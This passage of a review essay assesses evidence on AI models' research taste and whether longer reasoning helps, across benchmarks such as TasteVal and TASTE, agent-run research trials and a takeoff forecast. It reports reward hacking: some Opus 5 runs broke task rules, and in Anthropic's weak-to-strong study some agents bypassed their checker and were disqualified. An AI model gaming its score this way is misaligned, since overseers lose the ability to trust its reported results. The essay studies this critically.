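None of the 540 was invented. Jaffe and Sherburn then labelled about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including failed ones, and found no inventions either. The composed class was the largest in runs with a multiplier above 0.5, and the tuned class was the largest in runs below 0.5. At most one in 30 submissions from any model before GPT-5.6 Sol was modified.

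The human experts submitted no inventions either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A person with 40 hours on one processor has good reason to combine methods that already work. The absence of inventions therefore shows that the tasks don't call for them or don't reward them within the budget, and it can't show that the models are less original than the experts. For the same reason, TasteVal gives no information on whether longer reasoning makes a model more inventive.

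### Predicting the scores

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill separately on 1,173 experiments from their main trials, some designed by models and some by people. The forecaster reads the task, the experiment's description, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores, then predicts the validation score.

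Jaffe and Sherburn divide each forecast's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If the scores had been changing by 0.02 on average and a forecast misses by 0.01, the scaled error is 0.5. Predicting the run's latest score gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting its best score so far gives 0.561. To estimate the lowest error any forecaster could achieve, they repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds. Chance variation alone produced an error of 0.211. The true limit is somewhat higher, because the Coder can also implement the same description in slightly different ways.

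The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the latest score and this limit, which corresponds to an error of about 0.41. Progress has been slow, about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on that trend models would close 90% of the gap only around October 2030. Over roughly the same period, the compute multiplier of the leading models rose about 85-fold. The two measures have different units, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better experiment design doesn't come mainly from forecasting scores more accurately. Noticing a bug, abandoning a bad run or following up a surprise may matter more, and a forecasting test measures none of these.

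The test adds a useful estimate of the noise, which Bansal and colleagues lacked. But it ran each model at only one setting, so it can't show what longer reasoning contributes.

### Judgment or the optimization of a number

According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He based this partly on TasteVal's three-month doubling time and partly on recent mathematical results that looked creative to him.

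TasteVal arguably measures how efficiently a model improves a given number rather than what researchers mean by taste. The Researcher is given the problem, the definition of success and a scoring program that usually takes less than ten minutes, and only has to raise the score. Hiding the score seems to cut the models' efficiency by about half, and the best submissions recombine known methods. In the trial that AI as Normal Technology reported, the agents whose papers human researchers rejected had no score to raise.

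Jaffe and Sherburn concede most of the facts behind this objection. They claim to measure only the experimental part of research taste and say they leave out the choice of problems. They also designed the tasks to be easy to verify, and they warn that both features may make progress look faster or further advanced than it is. They say the models have mostly become better at shallow and moderate optimization, which means tuning settings and adapting existing methods, and that progress could slow if further gains require new ideas. On METR's scale of 16 kinds of messiness, they gave their tasks an average of 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for METR's own tasks. They add that they did the scoring themselves and that the kinds their tasks lack are among the most important at the frontier.

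They disagree with the objection about what to call the remainder. They define experimental taste as efficiency in the use of experiments, so for them, reaching a score with half the computing time counts as taste. There is a reasonable case for this definition. GPT-4 had the same Coder and the same visible scores as Opus 5.5 and did about 85 times worse, so having a score to aim at is clearly not enough. A Researcher with 40 hours can run only a couple of dozen of the thousands of possible experiments, and choosing them well is a large part of what a supervisor teaches a doctoral student.

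The leading models did not get ahead by cheating either. An auditing model, Opus 5.5, examined every run for scores obtained in ways the task forbids, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked the submissions it flagged by hand. The audit found no violations in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5 at max effort. Opus 5 had violations in 2% of its runs at low effort and 4% at medium effort. However, an auditor related to the models it audits may miss violations because it may judge what is allowed in the same way they do.

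The objection narrows the conclusion that the effort experiment can support but does not overturn it. Longer reasoning probably improved how Opus 5 chose and interpreted experiments when each experiment returned a clean number. This is part of research judgment and goes beyond solving problems with an answer key. Extending the finding to work without such a number depends on the messy tasks, where performance was lower and the gain from longer reasoning was not measured.

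### What the trend does to a takeoff forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. They estimate that the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points. Substituting the faster rate raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. It also moves the median arrival of artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raises the probability that it arrives before 2030 from 46% to 69%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that small experiments on one processor improve at the same rate as frontier research, and that the unmeasured parts of taste, such as choosing problems, improve just as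 quickly. The 95% interval for the 4.6-point estimate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's value.

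## Comparisons with researchers' own choices of ideas and questions

The assumption that models get better at choosing problems as fast as they get better at running experiments is hard to test, because there is no score for a choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every Researcher a problem rather than letting it choose one. Several other groups have compared models with researchers' own choices, and one of them also varied reasoning effort.

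### Turning opinions into an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 prompts. In one prompt, defenses against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in deployment, and the task is to propose research that would help. Each proposal describes a problem, some research questions, a deliverable and an approach in a couple of hundred words.

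Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, four of them for each prompt. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes of discussion.

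Baig and colleagues found that each researcher's first preferences agreed with those of the two researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, which is about chance. After the discussions, the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence agreed with the other pair's 68% of the time. Averaging two partners' first scores gave only 57% agreement, so the conversation itself seems to have helped, though the 68% and 57% figures each come from only about 50 comparisons.

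Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, because four proposals had dominated the set. This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well another expert would do, they drew a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair, and the higher-scoring proposal matched the label 77% of the time. A more usual check, which uses only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

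The 77% figure estimates human performance, and a model could score higher. Suppose each researcher independently sides with the majority of the field with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.77 when q is about 0.87. A model that always chose the majority view would therefore score about 87%. But one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

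### Strong models near chance

Claude Fable 5 scored highest (60%) of the 19 models at their highest effort settings, followed by Kimi K3 (59%). Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues give each model an interval of roughly ten points either way, so Fable 5 is clearly below the human estimate and only just above chance, and the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

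Some of the errors occurred because the models judged proposals by how well they answered the prompt. The instructions, which were the same for the models and the researchers, said to judge each proposal on its merits instead. When both proposals answered the same prompt, the models still relied mainly on how well each one answered it in 42% of their explanations. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs from different prompts but only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same prompt. Hiding the prompt raised the average accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

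This may be a habit from training, which rewards a model for doing what the prompt asks. It persisted at maximum reasoning effort.

The models also failed to use relevant knowledge they had. Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel relative to the published literature. The models' answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. Those preferences instead followed the models' judgments of importance, which had little relation to what the researchers preferred. In principle, longer reasoning could help, because the model already has the information and only has to give it the right weight.

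### Low effort against maximum effort

Fable 5 was right on 48% of the pairs at low effort and 60% at max. In a harder version, the model scored one proposal at a time, and Baig and colleagues inferred its preferences from the scores. Fable 5's accuracy in that version rose from 46% to 58%. Of the 16 models they ran at more than one effort setting, only Fable 5 improved in both versions.

A gain of 12 points on 92 pairs is 11 more correct answers. If effort made no difference but a quarter of a model's answers changed at random between low and max effort, its score would typically move by about five points, and about one time in six, at least one of 16 models would appear to gain 12 or more. Luck is less likely because Fable 5 gained as much in the second version and also improved on the 52 pairs left after excluding the four most frequent proposals. But these tests reuse the same proposals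 and labels, so they are not independent confirmation. The gain is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

Changes to the prompt mattered as much as reasoning effort. The table gives accuracy at each model's highest effort setting. In the standard test, the model reads the researchers' scoring instructions and predicts a particular researcher's preference.

| Model | Standard test | Without the instructions | Asked for its own opinion | With examples of researchers' scores |
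|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 46 | 60 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 58 | 60 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 40 | 55 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 46 | 62 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 46 | 47 | 54 |

Without the instructions, Fable 5 at max effort did no better than it had at low effort with them. Longer reasoning may therefore have helped it apply someone else's written standard, which would fit the idea that reasoning helps once a model has the relevant knowledge. Testing this would require also running Fable 5 at low effort without the instructions. More effort also generally helped models less when they gave their own opinion than when they predicted a researcher's, and a laboratory that wants to replace its researchers' judgment needs the model's own judgment.

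Showing models examples of earlier scores didn't reliably help either. Models often inferred crude rules from them, such as which techniques a researcher liked. One explanation described a researcher as a conservative scorer who usually gave a 3 and disliked proposals that relied on synthetic data. That may describe the researcher accurately, but it isn't a reason to think a proposal is good.

The test also covered only a modest range of reasoning effort. The models in the main comparison averaged between several hundred and several thousand tokens per judgment, far fewer than the Super-Think version of Opus 5 could write during one experiment. Reasoning at that length might change the result, especially if the model could also look up earlier work.

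### What models propose against what a field publishes

A model that judges proposals well may still write poor ones. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write proposals. Agents running on six language models searched literature frozen at the end of 2025 in four research areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with 11,566 papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026.

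A language model summarized each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then checked whether any similar proposal agreed with a paper under each heading, and rare kinds of agreement counted for more. Two papers in the same field seldom share an approach, so Zhong and colleagues also measured how closely the 2026 papers matched each other and called this the human level. The agents' proposals reached about 18% of that level, and their choices of earlier work to cite reached about 26%.

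When Zhong and colleagues made the sets of proposals between 4 and 17 times larger, matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. Giving the models more background, such as an overview of the field's most common tasks and methods, didn't help much either. The published comparisons vary the model, the background and the number of proposals, but not the length of reasoning before each proposal, so they don't show whether longer reasoning improves matching.

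The main finding is that agents identify researchers' problems more easily than their approaches, but the evidence is mixed. In Zhong and colleagues' breakdown of two models' scores by heading, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched a small share of the human problems and almost none of the research plans, while Llama 4 Scout stayed at roughly a third of the human level under every heading. Human papers also match each other far more often on problems than on approaches, so part of the difference comes from approaches being more specific.

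Eleven reviewers also read 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals that resembled no 2026 paper did worst, which is some evidence that they were weak ideas rather than good ones the field had overlooked. But the reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as written by AI, so they may have marked them down for their style. The comparison also favored the papers because researchers seldom publish ideas that failed.

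### Better designs and worse questions

Of these comparisons, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) most clearly separates how to study something from what to study. Hall and Myers had 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model wrote 15 proposals after reading summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist and Hall's former advisor. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

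Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which is weak evidence because the two groups differ in other ways. From January 2026, almost every new leading model produced designs that beat Snyder's. These models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident or a rule, rather than anyone's choice, determines who is affected by a policy.

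Their questions did not improve in the same way. Yang (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of the design comparisons. But no OpenAI model won half of the question comparisons, and Astra 6.2 did worse on them than some of the company's weaker models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was the only model whose questions clearly beat Snyder's.

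I would discount both results somewhat. Snyder published many of these papers decades ago, when standards for causal evidence were lower, and the graders saw proposals rather than finished studies. The result on questions has a more serious problem, because Hall and Myers found that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They suggest that people may value a research question partly because a human chose it, in which case there is no standard for a model to meet.

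Random grading would explain a lack of progress but not a consistent deficit, because every model would have won about half of its comparisons. The models' steady shortfall implies that the graders shared some standard, though perhaps mainly the AI graders did. Disagreement among graders also makes Fable 5.1's lead hard to interpret, because one of 19 models could stand out by luck.

The main comparison is between successive models, so it can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. But designs remained poor for more than a year after the first reasoning models appeared, so, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's trials, training in long reasoning was probably not enough until models had also learned what a good design looked like.

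### Why these tests show level and not gain

Smaller tests have the same limits. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project by Parv Mahajan and two collaborators, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how quickly they gathered citations. A model then compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, which gave a second ranking, calculated the way chess ratings are. The correlation between the two rankings was the measure of taste. With only 38 papers, the uncertainty in the correlation is about 0.16, which is too large to detect a moderate benefit from more reasoning. Zhong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ho and colleagues in which model judges rated unsound ideas as sound, but this again describes how good the judges were without showing whether more reasoning would have helped them.

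Expert opinions are expensive, so these tests are small. If a quarter of a model's answers change between low and max effort, a researcher would need nearly 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain. *TASTE* has 92, which is too few to detect even a 12-point gain reliably. Most models didn't improve in *TASTE*, but this is therefore only weak evidence that longer reasoning didn't help them.

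Disagreement among the experts also shrinks any measured gain. If a label matches the majority view 87% of the time, as assumed earlier, a model that gets ten points better at identifying the majority view improves its score by only about seven points. Larger collections of human choices exist, such as the journal decisions that Gong and colleagues used, but they record what editors accepted rather than careful comparisons of two ideas.

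### Whether agreement is the same as being right

All of these tests count a model as wrong when it disagrees with researchers. Suppose a model, after longer reasoning, correctly finds that a popular proposal can't work because the proposal's central measurement would come out the same whether or not the hypothesis were true. If the experts missed this in their ten minutes with the proposal, better judgment would lower the model's score. A model could also raise its score by getting better at predicting what people like. In either case, the score would mislead anyone who wanted to know which research to fund.

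There is good evidence that expert opinion can differ from results. Researchers recruited by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance at predicting which of two methods had won. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Si and colleagues in which ideas written by models at first looked better than human ones, but the advantage narrowed once people carried them out. In *IdeaTaste*, Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest, but its overall rating came within three points of the published papers'.

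A second worry is that a standard based on current opinion would entrench that opinion. Musgrave's *The Machine Starts* describes the argument that once editors write their standards into a prompt for AI peer review, the views that dominate the discipline at that moment become permanent. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes a similar argument from history. A system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly, but it would never have found radio, which came from Maxwell's new and simpler theory. The example is persuasive that accurate prediction isn't enough to produce such a theory, but it doesn't show that a model able to reason at length couldn't propose one.

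This objection applies especially to *TASTE*, which keeps only the pairs on which one researcher had a strong preference. This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes many of the unusual proposals that divide experts, and some of those may be the most valuable.

Agreement still has some value despite this objection. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. About 32% came from misreading a proposal, unclear writing or not knowing about earlier work. In those cases at least one person was mistaken, and more careful reading could make the judges more accurate as well as more likely to agree. Another 23% came from different factual predictions, such as how well a technique would generalize, which an experiment could settle later. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility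 differently, and no experiment could resolve the disagreement.

The share that cannot be checked is therefore smaller than the phrase "matter of opinion" suggests, though this depends on how well Fable 5 sorted the cases, and another 19% fit none of the categories. A better test would have researchers carry out both proposals in some of the pairs where the disagreement is about facts, then score the model against the results. That would be slow and expensive, but a few dozen small projects could show whether the model or the majority was right more often.

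Until someone does this, matching experts is best treated as a measure of practical usefulness. A model that predicts a supervisor's verdicts can screen out proposals she would reject, which saves her time even if her verdicts are sometimes wrong. But matching her verdicts can't show that the model would choose better research than she does.

### Where longer reasoning could help

The split that Hall and Myers found makes some sense given what reasoning can do. Suppose a proposal compares turnout in states that did and did not adopt voting by mail. States where turnout was already high may have been more eager to adopt it, so the comparison would attribute to the policy a difference that existed before it. A model can find this flaw from the proposal alone by reasoning about which states adopted the policy and why. It can then look for a court ruling or a population threshold that forced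 the policy on some counties, and check the new design for the same flaw. Each step builds on the previous one and needs no new data.

A model can't derive from the proposal whether turnout is worth studying, because that depends on what other researchers would do with the answer and how much anyone cares about it. But it can reason through some parts of choosing a question. It can search for an existing answer, work out whether any possible result would change a decision, and check whether the available data could distinguish between the possible answers. Longer reasoning could plausibly help a model eliminate bad questions, but do little to help it choose between two good ones.

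This predicts that more effort should improve designs more than questions, but no published comparison tests it directly. *IdeaTaste* seems to show the opposite, since its agents arrived at the same problems as human researchers more often than the same approaches, but the two tests measure different things. Naming a problem that many researchers work on is easier than picking one that graders find more important than Snyder's. *IdeaTaste* also mostly used small, cheap models that had not caught up with the leading models in design.

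Some of the data for a direct test already exist. The researchers who judged the proposals for *TASTE* scored the approach separately from the problem and research questions. Fable 5 could predict both scores at low and at max effort. If max effort improved its predictions of the approach score much more than those of the other score, the extra reasoning would be helping with design. If both improved equally, the distinction between designing a study and choosing its question would matter less for longer reasoning than Hall and Myers' results suggest.

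## Complete research projects and developers' own reports

Over the weeks of a research project, a researcher has to decide what a disappointing result means, whether to continue and when to start again. Agents that run a whole project make these decisions too, so the quality of their papers reflects research judgment more fully than a choice between two proposals does. But projects are expensive, and hardly anyone has run the same project with different amounts of reasoning.

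### Two questions from unpublished papers

In the most thorough trial, reported by AI as Normal Technology, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) took the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote it then reviewed the agent's result as they would a conference submission. In this design, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

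One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other was about models that read a table of labelled examples, such as clinical records, and predict the labels of new rows. Their accuracy can drop without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy falls, and to explain why the alarm wouldn't work as well on other kinds of model.

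Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 at extra high effort, running in an open-source agent program called OpenClaw. It had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. It also had $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning and separate credit for graphics processors. It could search the web, start subagents (copies of itself with a fresh memory) and check its remaining time and money at any point. Its instructions were to get reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

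The authors clearly rejected both papers.

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the agent settled on an approach | 5 hours | about 14 hours |
| Share of the $3,000 spent | just over a third | about 40% |
| Works cited (original paper) | 16 (52) | 36 (69) |
| Authors' overall score, from 1 to 6 | 2 | 1 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken processor set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers, and people stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nearly all who answered the relevant question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

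### How the agents lost promising ideas

The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when the agents tested them. In the personality project, the agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration. It tried one, saw some basic positive results and never tried the other two. In the alarm project, the agent rejected six approaches one after another, based on small experiments with data it had artificially altered. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist.

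Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, said that in his experience the signals the agent tried don't work. The agent was therefore probably right about each of them, but Nguyen called the argument a "proof by example", since a few failures don't show that every other approach will fail too.

Small experiments make this kind of mistake likely. Suppose one of six approaches works, and the agent tests each approach once, with a 30% chance of detecting one that works. The agent will then discard the good approach 70% of the time and conclude that nothing works. Tests large enough to detect it 80% of the time would reduce that risk to 20%. A model can do this calculation before running anything, so longer reasoning ought to help, but agents at extra high effort ran the small tests anyway.

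The agents also started with their most ambitious idea, so each time they rejected an idea too hastily, they moved on to a duller one. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, saw the hypotheses grow "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded earlier ones.

The AI reviews should have led the agents to change course. Over up to fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent reviewing the drafts never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised, including the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents gave major and minor complaints similar weight and mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Models in *TASTE* made a similar mistake when they recognized which proposal was more novel but gave novelty little weight in their preferences.

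The reviews may have been less useful than they look, though. A reviewer that rejects every draft gives the agent no reason to prefer one direction to another, and Kirgis and colleagues did not have a good paper to test whether the reviewer would accept one.

### Whether more reasoning would have helped

The agents may have failed because they didn't reason as much as they could have. Both spent less than half their money, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. They rarely asked a subagent with a fresh memory to rethink the project. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The researchers also mention that testers on another benchmark had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue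 whenever it stopped early. If stopping early is the problem, a program that keeps the agent reasoning, like the Super-Think version in *TasteVal*, might produce better research.

The other explanation is that the agents would have used extra reasoning to do more of the same. The 24-hour extension gives some evidence for this. The personality agent spent part of it on a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed, and the alarm agent's final draft still got a "Weak Reject" from its own reviewer. Each project had already cost over $1,000 in model use, more than twice the total cost of a Super-Think run in *TasteVal*, though the agents must have used much of that on coding and rereading their own notes. The human reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the logic of the conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central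 flaws, but they tentatively think that more reasoning within each step might have helped. They couldn't test the highest effort setting because the agents often timed out at that setting.

#### A run that spent everything

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. They used the "ultra" setting, in which the model coordinates several agents, and kept the time and money limits the same. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its draft and the program made the agent continue.

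This agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to test one at a larger scale, and it had a few hundred dollars left to write the paper. Kirgis and colleagues found no novel contribution and many of the same faults, although this agent did find a dataset in which the shift had occurred naturally.

The run is evidence against the idea that unspent money caused the failures, because the agent spent its whole budget and still failed. But it was a single run with a different model in a different program, and too little money could also explain the failure, since the agent ran out before it could properly test its best idea. Either way, the agent misjudged how to divide its money between exploring and confirming a result. In the effort experiments by Sun and colleagues, models were similarly poor at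 choosing their own effort level.

#### The pilots without reasoning

Only one part of the trial compared different amounts of reasoning. Before the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues had Opus 4.8 agents work on the same two questions with reasoning switched off. These agents skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that higher reasoning effort improved the results.

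Besides changing the effort, however, they revised the agents' instructions after the pilots to prevent the failures they had seen in the logs. One new rule barred the agent from writing the paper before it had explored for 48 hours, unless a subagent agreed that it had explored enough. The original authors never saw the pilot papers, so the comparison rests on the opinion of the team that ran the experiment and knew which version produced each paper.

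At face value, the pilots suggest that reasoning improved the agents' reading and writing, but they made the same errors of judgment with and without it. This fits rather poorly with the hypothesis that longer reasoning helps only where answers can be checked immediately, since no program can check a literature review. It fits no better with the hypothesis that reasoning helps judgment generally. With only four runs, the pilots are weak evidence for or against either hypothesis.

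#### Other explanations for the rejections

Other features of the trial could have contributed to the failures. A bug in OpenClaw crashed the agents' sessions 14 times in the alarm project and 5 times in the personality project, and each restart erased part of what the agent had in memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because both projects failed in similar ways. The instructions also required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the alarm agent to present its failures as a finding.

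The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. In an aside that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could miss that point and still do good research. But his other complaints, such as a vocabulary count that may partly measure its own training data, don't depend on his preferred approach.

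The researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief. These explanations suggest different remedies, because longer reasoning might help an agent question an early belief, but it is less clear that it would help an agent come up with a new idea.

A smaller experiment could distinguish them. Kirgis and colleagues published the logs of the personality project, so researchers could cut the logs off at the fifth hour, give a model all the information the agent had by then, and ask whether to settle on the first method or test the other two. Asking this a hundred times each at low and max effort would cost far less than a second project, and would show whether longer reasoning changes the decision that did the most damage.

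### The AI Scientist and its compute curve

The best-known claim that more computation improves whole research papers comes from the AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), also published in *Nature*, describes the system. Language models propose ideas and discard those too close to existing work. The system then writes and runs experiments in a branching search, in which each new experiment repairs or extends an earlier one, and finally writes the paper.

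The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three average papers.

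People also supplied some of the judgment. For the successful paper, they chose one of 25 ideas, one of 8 attempts at the experiments and one of 24 drafts. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same paper without this filtering, but someone would still have had to find it among many others. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the paper's code, they found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, a flaw that reviewers reading only the paper could hardly have noticed.

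#### More experiments, not longer thought

Yamada and colleagues report that papers improved with newer models and with more computation. In the *Nature* version, a model's release date accounts for about 52% of the variation in the papers' scores (R² = 0.517). The models differ in many ways besides how long they reason.

The other comparison used Claude Sonnet 4 to write all the experiments and let the search run 4, 8, 16 or 32 of them for each paper. Yamada and colleagues describe the link between computation and quality as strong, and show average scores rising with the number of experiments. The gain must be modest in absolute terms, because even with 16 or more experiments at each stage of the search, recent models' papers on average only approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

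A larger budget gave the system more experimental results to choose from, so the experiment doesn't test longer reasoning. It also started from three fixed ideas and varied only the later stages, so it can't show whether more computation leads to better ideas.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Each point on the curve comes from six papers, two for each idea, and an automated reviewer scored each paper five times. Yamada and colleagues treated these as 30 independent scores when they calculated the error bars. If the five reviews of a paper always agreed, the correct error bars would be about 2.2 times as wide.

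*ScientistOne* (2026) reports a related experiment with another research system, on tasks that return a score. This system also builds a branching tree of candidate solutions, each of which it can revise several times. On four of five tasks, a wide tree with 100 candidates and up to 4 scored versions of each matched or beat a tree with 25 candidates and up to 20 versions of each. Deeper searches and larger budgets brought diminishing returns once the search had covered the main strategies. Each configuration ran only once, but the result suggests that trying more approaches can help more than refining a few.

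#### An AI reviewer as the judge

Every score on the AI Scientist's compute curve comes from OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model that writes five reviews of each paper and combines them into a verdict. Sakana AI says this reviewer is as reliable as human reviewers, based on its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers). It reached 66% on papers published after its training data ends. Human committees also reached 66% in a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees.

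The automated reviewer and the human committees make different errors. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the recent papers that the conference had rejected, while the human committees accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected. The automated reviewer missed 17% of the good papers, compared with 52% for the human committees.

Suppose 10 of 100 machine-written papers deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of those and 47 of the others, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would deserve it, compared with about 24% for the human committees. An agent that relied on such a reviewer to decide when its paper was finished would usually stop too early. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewer never accepted anything, which shows how much a reviewer's leniency depends on the model and its instructions.

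The compute curve would be distorted if the reviewer preferred papers that look thorough. A paper based on 32 experiments has more results and comparisons to report than one based on 4, and a reviewer could reward this even if the main finding were no sounder. Accepting too many papers wouldn't by itself distort the curve, because the curve compares average scores and a lenient reviewer is lenient at every budget. Yamada and colleagues checked the reviewer against conference decisions on human papers, which doesn't show how it treats machine-written papers of different lengths and polish.

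### Nine researchers with one score

Agents did much better when Anthropic gave them a question with a measurable answer. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and ideal training would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that brings it to 75% scores 0.75.

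Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours in total, so the agents worked roughly seven times as many hours. The agents also shared their findings and could submit each idea to a server that returned its score.

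Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. This depends on having a good checker to identify which attempts succeed, and some agents found ways around theirs. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and did not use the weak model at all. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

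The best method also worked less well on other tasks and models. On tasks the agents hadn't seen, it scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system. The runner-up method made programming worse. A researcher with good judgment would want to know early whether a method depends on quirks of two small models, but the agents' score didn't reward checking this.

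Anthropic varied the agents' starting points but not how long they reasoned. When each agent began from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, the group explored widely. Without the suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, as one would expect from copies of a single model. They made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Longer reasoning may have the same problem, because a long chain of thought has only one starting point. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, a few vague suggestions might have helped the agents more than a larger budget did.

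A detailed workflow, in contrast, held Anthropic's agents back. Without one, they ran small tests before committing to large ones. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also began with small tests but treated the results as final. The difference may come from the score, which let Anthropic's agents return to an idea and see at once whether a change had improved it.

### What companies report about their own research

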